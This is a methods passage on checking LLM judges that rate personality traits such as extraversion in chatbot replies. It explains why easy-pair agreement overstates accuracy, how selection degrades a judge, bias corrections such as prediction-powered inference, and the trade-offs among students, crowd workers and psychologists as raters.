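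Some judges have been checked only against another model that was itself validated against human ratings. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to score 53 traits and, on three of them, compared it with GPT-4.1-mini, which others had validated against human ratings. The two judges gave similar results, and the researchers claim only that this supports "exploratory mapping". They had both judges score a third model's responses so that neither would grade itself. But gpt-oss-20b was also one of the two models in the main study, where it did grade its own responses.

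### Why easy pairs overstate agreement

Both steering papers that reported agreement above 90 per cent measured it on easy pairs. Izawa and colleagues paired responses that the judge had scored above 80 with responses it had scored between 10 and 30, and kept only coherent ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used pairs with one score above 70 and the other below 20. In both studies, people chose which response showed more of the trait, so guessing would have matched the judge half the time.

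A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose the judge's scores and a reader's impressions are normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ. If the judge's scores for two replies differ by g standard deviations, the reader agrees about which is higher with probability

Φ( ρg / √(2(1 − ρ²)) )

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The table uses a mediocre judge, with ρ = 0.6.

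| Pair | Reader agrees with the judge |
|---|---|
| Scores 0.5 standard deviations apart | 60% |
| Two random replies | 70% |
| Scores 2.5 standard deviations apart | 91% |

So this judge could match the published figures on easy pairs and still do little better than chance on close ones. A much better judge would also do well on easy pairs, so the figures don't show whether the judges in the two papers are mediocre or good. The test does rule out a judge that ignores the trait or scores it backwards.

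The difference matters when the results depend on smaller gaps. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compare a model at many points in its training and warn that the judge's preferences about how a trait should sound may affect fine-grained differences. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had also filtered the texts they used to build their trait directions, so any such preference could have influenced both the steering and the scores. They repeated the evaluation with a DeepSeek judge to check robustness, but human ratings of close pairs would have been a more direct test.

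Agreement also rises when researchers leave out texts that divide the human raters. *The Company You Keep* excluded three of its 55 responses because all three annotators had given different labels. The judge matched the majority label on 43 of the remaining 52 (82.7 per cent). Counting the three excluded responses as misses would lower the figure to 78 per cent. Leaving them out is defensible, since they have no majority label, but the reader should see both figures.

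The effect is much larger in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025). Students classified about 3,000 statements by the aspect of personality each expressed, and the researchers compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels with the students' majority labels. The model matched 76.2 per cent of the majority labels when the students were unanimous and 51.6 per cent when they weren't.

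The developer can avoid the problem by choosing pairs whose score gaps are similar to the gap between the models she is comparing. If her old and new models average 52 and 81, many of her pairs should have gaps of around 30 points. If she is choosing between two fine-tuned models that score 79 and 81, she needs pairs with close scores, and she should report agreement for them separately.

### Why a check on ordinary replies is not enough

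A judge's agreement with people can fall once it has selected the training data. For example, a judge might have a single fault, which is that it calls a reply extraverted if the tone is enthusiastic, even when nothing in it is sociable and readers don't find it extraverted. If 4 in 100 of the starting model's replies are like this, the judge agrees with people on 96 per cent of them.

The developer then uses this judge to select her training data. If replies that the judge rates differently from people make up 25 in 100 of the new model's output, agreement falls to 75 per cent, although the judge hasn't changed. A larger validation on the starting model would only have measured the original 96 per cent agreement more precisely.

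*PERSONA*'s human check covers responses from its own steering method, which is the right choice for that paper. Another developer who fine-tunes a model on the replies that GPT-4.1-mini rated highest can't cite the 0.91 as evidence about that model, because the check didn't include its responses. For the same reason, she needs new human labels after each further round of selection.

### Correcting the judge's rate

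A small set of human labels can show that a judge is biased and also correct the judge's figure. Suppose an LLM judge labels 82 per cent of 2,000 replies from the fine-tuned model as high in extraversion. The developer draws another 200 replies from the same model at random and has people label them. The judge labels 162 of these (81 per cent) as high in extraversion, while people label 136 (68 per cent) that way.

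| | People say yes | People say no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes | 132 | 30 |
| Judge says no | 4 | 34 |

The judge says yes too often by 13 points, so she subtracts 13 from its figure on the large set:

82 − (81 − 68) = 69 per cent

Two things make this estimate uncertain. The 2,000 replies are only a sample of what the model can write, and the 13 points come from just 200 replies. People and the judge disagreed about 34 of these, or 17 per cent, so the margin of error is

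1.96 × √( 0.82 × 0.18 / 2000 + (0.17 − 0.13²) / 200 ) = 0.057

or about 5.7 points. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Scoring another 10,000 replies with the judge would hardly help, while more human labels would.

The uncorrected figure would have been 82 per cent with a margin of 1.7 points, a range that looks far more precise but excludes the corrected value. With the human labels alone, she would have reported 68 per cent with a margin of 6.5 points. Adding the judge's 2,000 scores therefore improves the precision only modestly, about as much as adding 60 human labels would. A more accurate judge would improve it more.

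This method is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which combines a large set of automatic predictions with a small set of trusted labels. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight of the automatic scores. In this example, it would give them about two-thirds of their full weight and reduce the margin to about 5.3 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares PPI++ with other corrections on win rates between pairs of models. When the judge's bias was substantial, none of the uncorrected 90 per cent intervals contained the true value, while the intervals from PPI++ and the other corrections contained it close to 90 per cent of the time.

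The developer can also correct the rate using the judge's two error rates. The judge rates as extraverted 97 per cent of the replies that people label extraverted (132 of 136) and 47 per cent of those they don't (30 of 64). With those error rates, a true rate of 70 per cent would produce the judge's figure of 82 per cent. The margin is wider, at about 9 points, because this judge is so poor at recognising replies without the trait.

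If the correction uses the judge's error rates, the trait need not be equally common in the labelled and test replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a bias-corrected estimate that can withstand a difference between the two sets, provided that both error rates stay the same. Selection makes that assumption doubtful, because it can fill a model's replies with cases that the judge gets wrong.

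The table also shows why agreement alone is a poor summary. The judge's rate is 13 points too high because 30 of its 34 errors go the same way, even though its agreement with the human raters is at a level many researchers would accept (166 of the 200 replies, or 83 per cent, with a kappa of 0.56). The judge in *Implicit Personality Representations* agreed with the majority label only 75 per cent of the time, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. It kept about 65 of the 100 responses, and people saw the intended pole in about 63. The developer should therefore report how many disagreements went each way.

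### Why each model needs its own correction

The developer mainly wants to know the gain, so she also needs a corrected figure for the starting model. Suppose the judge finds high extraversion in 40 per cent of that model's 2,000 replies. In another 200 of its replies, the judge again finds it in 40 per cent, while people find it in 38 per cent.

| | Judge's rate | Correction | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
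| Starting model | 40% | −2 | 38% |
| Fine-tuned model | 82% | −13 | 69% |
| Gain | 42 points | | 31 points |

If she had labelled replies from only one model and subtracted that model's correction from both rates, the gain would have stayed at 42 points, because subtracting the same number from both doesn't change the difference. The gain is inflated by 11 points because the judge overstates the fine-tuned model's rate by that much more than the starting model's.

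Differences have wider margins of error. If people and the judge disagreed about 20 of the starting model's 200 replies, the gain is 31 points with a margin of about 7.5, and the inflation is 11 points with a margin of about 7. This is good evidence of some inflation but a poor estimate of its size.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the same danger in comparisons of models on tasks with right and wrong answers. A shared correction fails when the judge's errors differ between the models. According to the paper, a small labelled set can also make a corrected estimate unstable. Correcting each model separately still leaves bias if the labelled replies differ from the replies being corrected, and the paper's diagnostics would not detect this. The developer should therefore use the same kinds of prompts, reply lengths and sampling settings for both sets of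 replies.

A company with ten fine-tuned models would need 2,000 labels at this rate. It could instead use the judge to pick two or three finalists, then have people label replies from those and the starting model. The judge's top-ranked model may be the one that benefits most from the judge's bias, so a lower-ranked model is worth including too.

### What people cannot settle

Automatic raters learn stereotypes from text that people wrote, so human readers share some of them. If readers associate exclamation marks with extraversion, they may also give the enthusiastic reply about kitchen cupboards a high rating. The human study would then confirm the automatic rater's score, even though nothing in the reply suggests sociability.

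That is not a problem if the developer claims only that users will find her chatbot outgoing. If she claims that it encourages people to spend time with others, she needs to count how often it suggests doing so. She can also have people rate the flat-tone rewrites from the earlier tests. If people's ratings drop as sharply as the judge's, both are responding to the same surface features.

Short replies give people little evidence too, and readers who are forced to choose may rely on small cues such as punctuation. Showing them several replies from the same model together helps. If readers' impressions of two different replies by one model correlate at only 0.3, then by a standard formula for combining measurements, impressions based on sets of five replies would correlate at about 0.68. The psychologists who checked PsychAdapter read texts in groups of five. However, such a study measures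 the model's general manner, so it can't validate a judge's score for a single reply.

Readers' impressions also don't show what a chatbot is really like. Even people's self-ratings agree only moderately with others' impressions of them, and a chatbot's questionnaire answers are just more of its text, so they are a doubtful standard for judging the rest of what it writes.

*Implicit Personality Representations* draws a similar distinction about fictional characters. Its human reference data come from more than 3 million anonymous survey sessions in which volunteers rated characters on traits such as cowardly or brave. When the researchers split the sessions into random halves, the two halves' ratings for a trait correlated at 0.865 on average. They take this as evidence that people share impressions of the characters, but say it does not show that the impressions are accurate. Likewise, close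 agreement among a chatbot's readers shows that its personality comes across clearly, but it doesn't show what the model will do in situations those readers never saw.

### Students, crowd workers and psychologists

Students are easy to recruit and can learn a definition in an hour, but their judgements vary. In the study where students classified statements, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.57. On average, two students gave the same label 70 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the students 63 per cent of the time, a lower rate than most students achieved but higher than eight of them. A developer who hired two of those eight would have a poor standard for checking her judge. To reduce this risk, she can have every candidate first label the same 20 practice replies, and exclude careless raters by a rule written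 down beforehand.

Crowd workers come closest to ordinary users and are affordable in large numbers. They are well suited to testing the claim that people will find the chatbot outgoing, especially if they resemble its intended users in age and language. Their work needs more checking, which can be done by repeating some pairs and including a few with obvious answers. Workers may also paste the replies into a chatbot and copy its answer, which would turn the human study into another LLM evaluation. They have less reason to do this if they are asked for quick choices between short replies.

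Trained psychologists are better at judging whether a reply shows extraversion as psychologists define it, or only agreeableness or a good mood. They are the best choice for testing a rubric, or for a paper that makes claims about the Big Five. But they are expensive, so studies tend to use only two or three, and each person's habits have a large effect on the result. They also learned the theory behind the rubric, so they may see assertiveness in a reply that most users would find rude.

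Colleagues of the researchers are the most convenient raters, and *Implicit Personality Representations* used them. But colleagues may have heard what the researchers hope to find, which is a particular problem when the study depends on hiding the target trait. In that study, the researchers did hide the intended pole and the judge's score, and the raters' task was simple, but outside raters are safer for a developer's headline result.

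Each of these studies used only one kind of rater, so they can't show which kind gives the most accurate ratings. For the extraverted chatbot, the developer could reasonably have crowd workers compare 200 pairs of replies, with three votes on each, and then have two psychologists label 50 of the same pairs. If the psychologists disagree with the crowd workers' majority vote far more often than they disagree with each other, the two groups probably understand extraversion differently. The developer should then report both results and base her claim about users on the crowd workers' votes.
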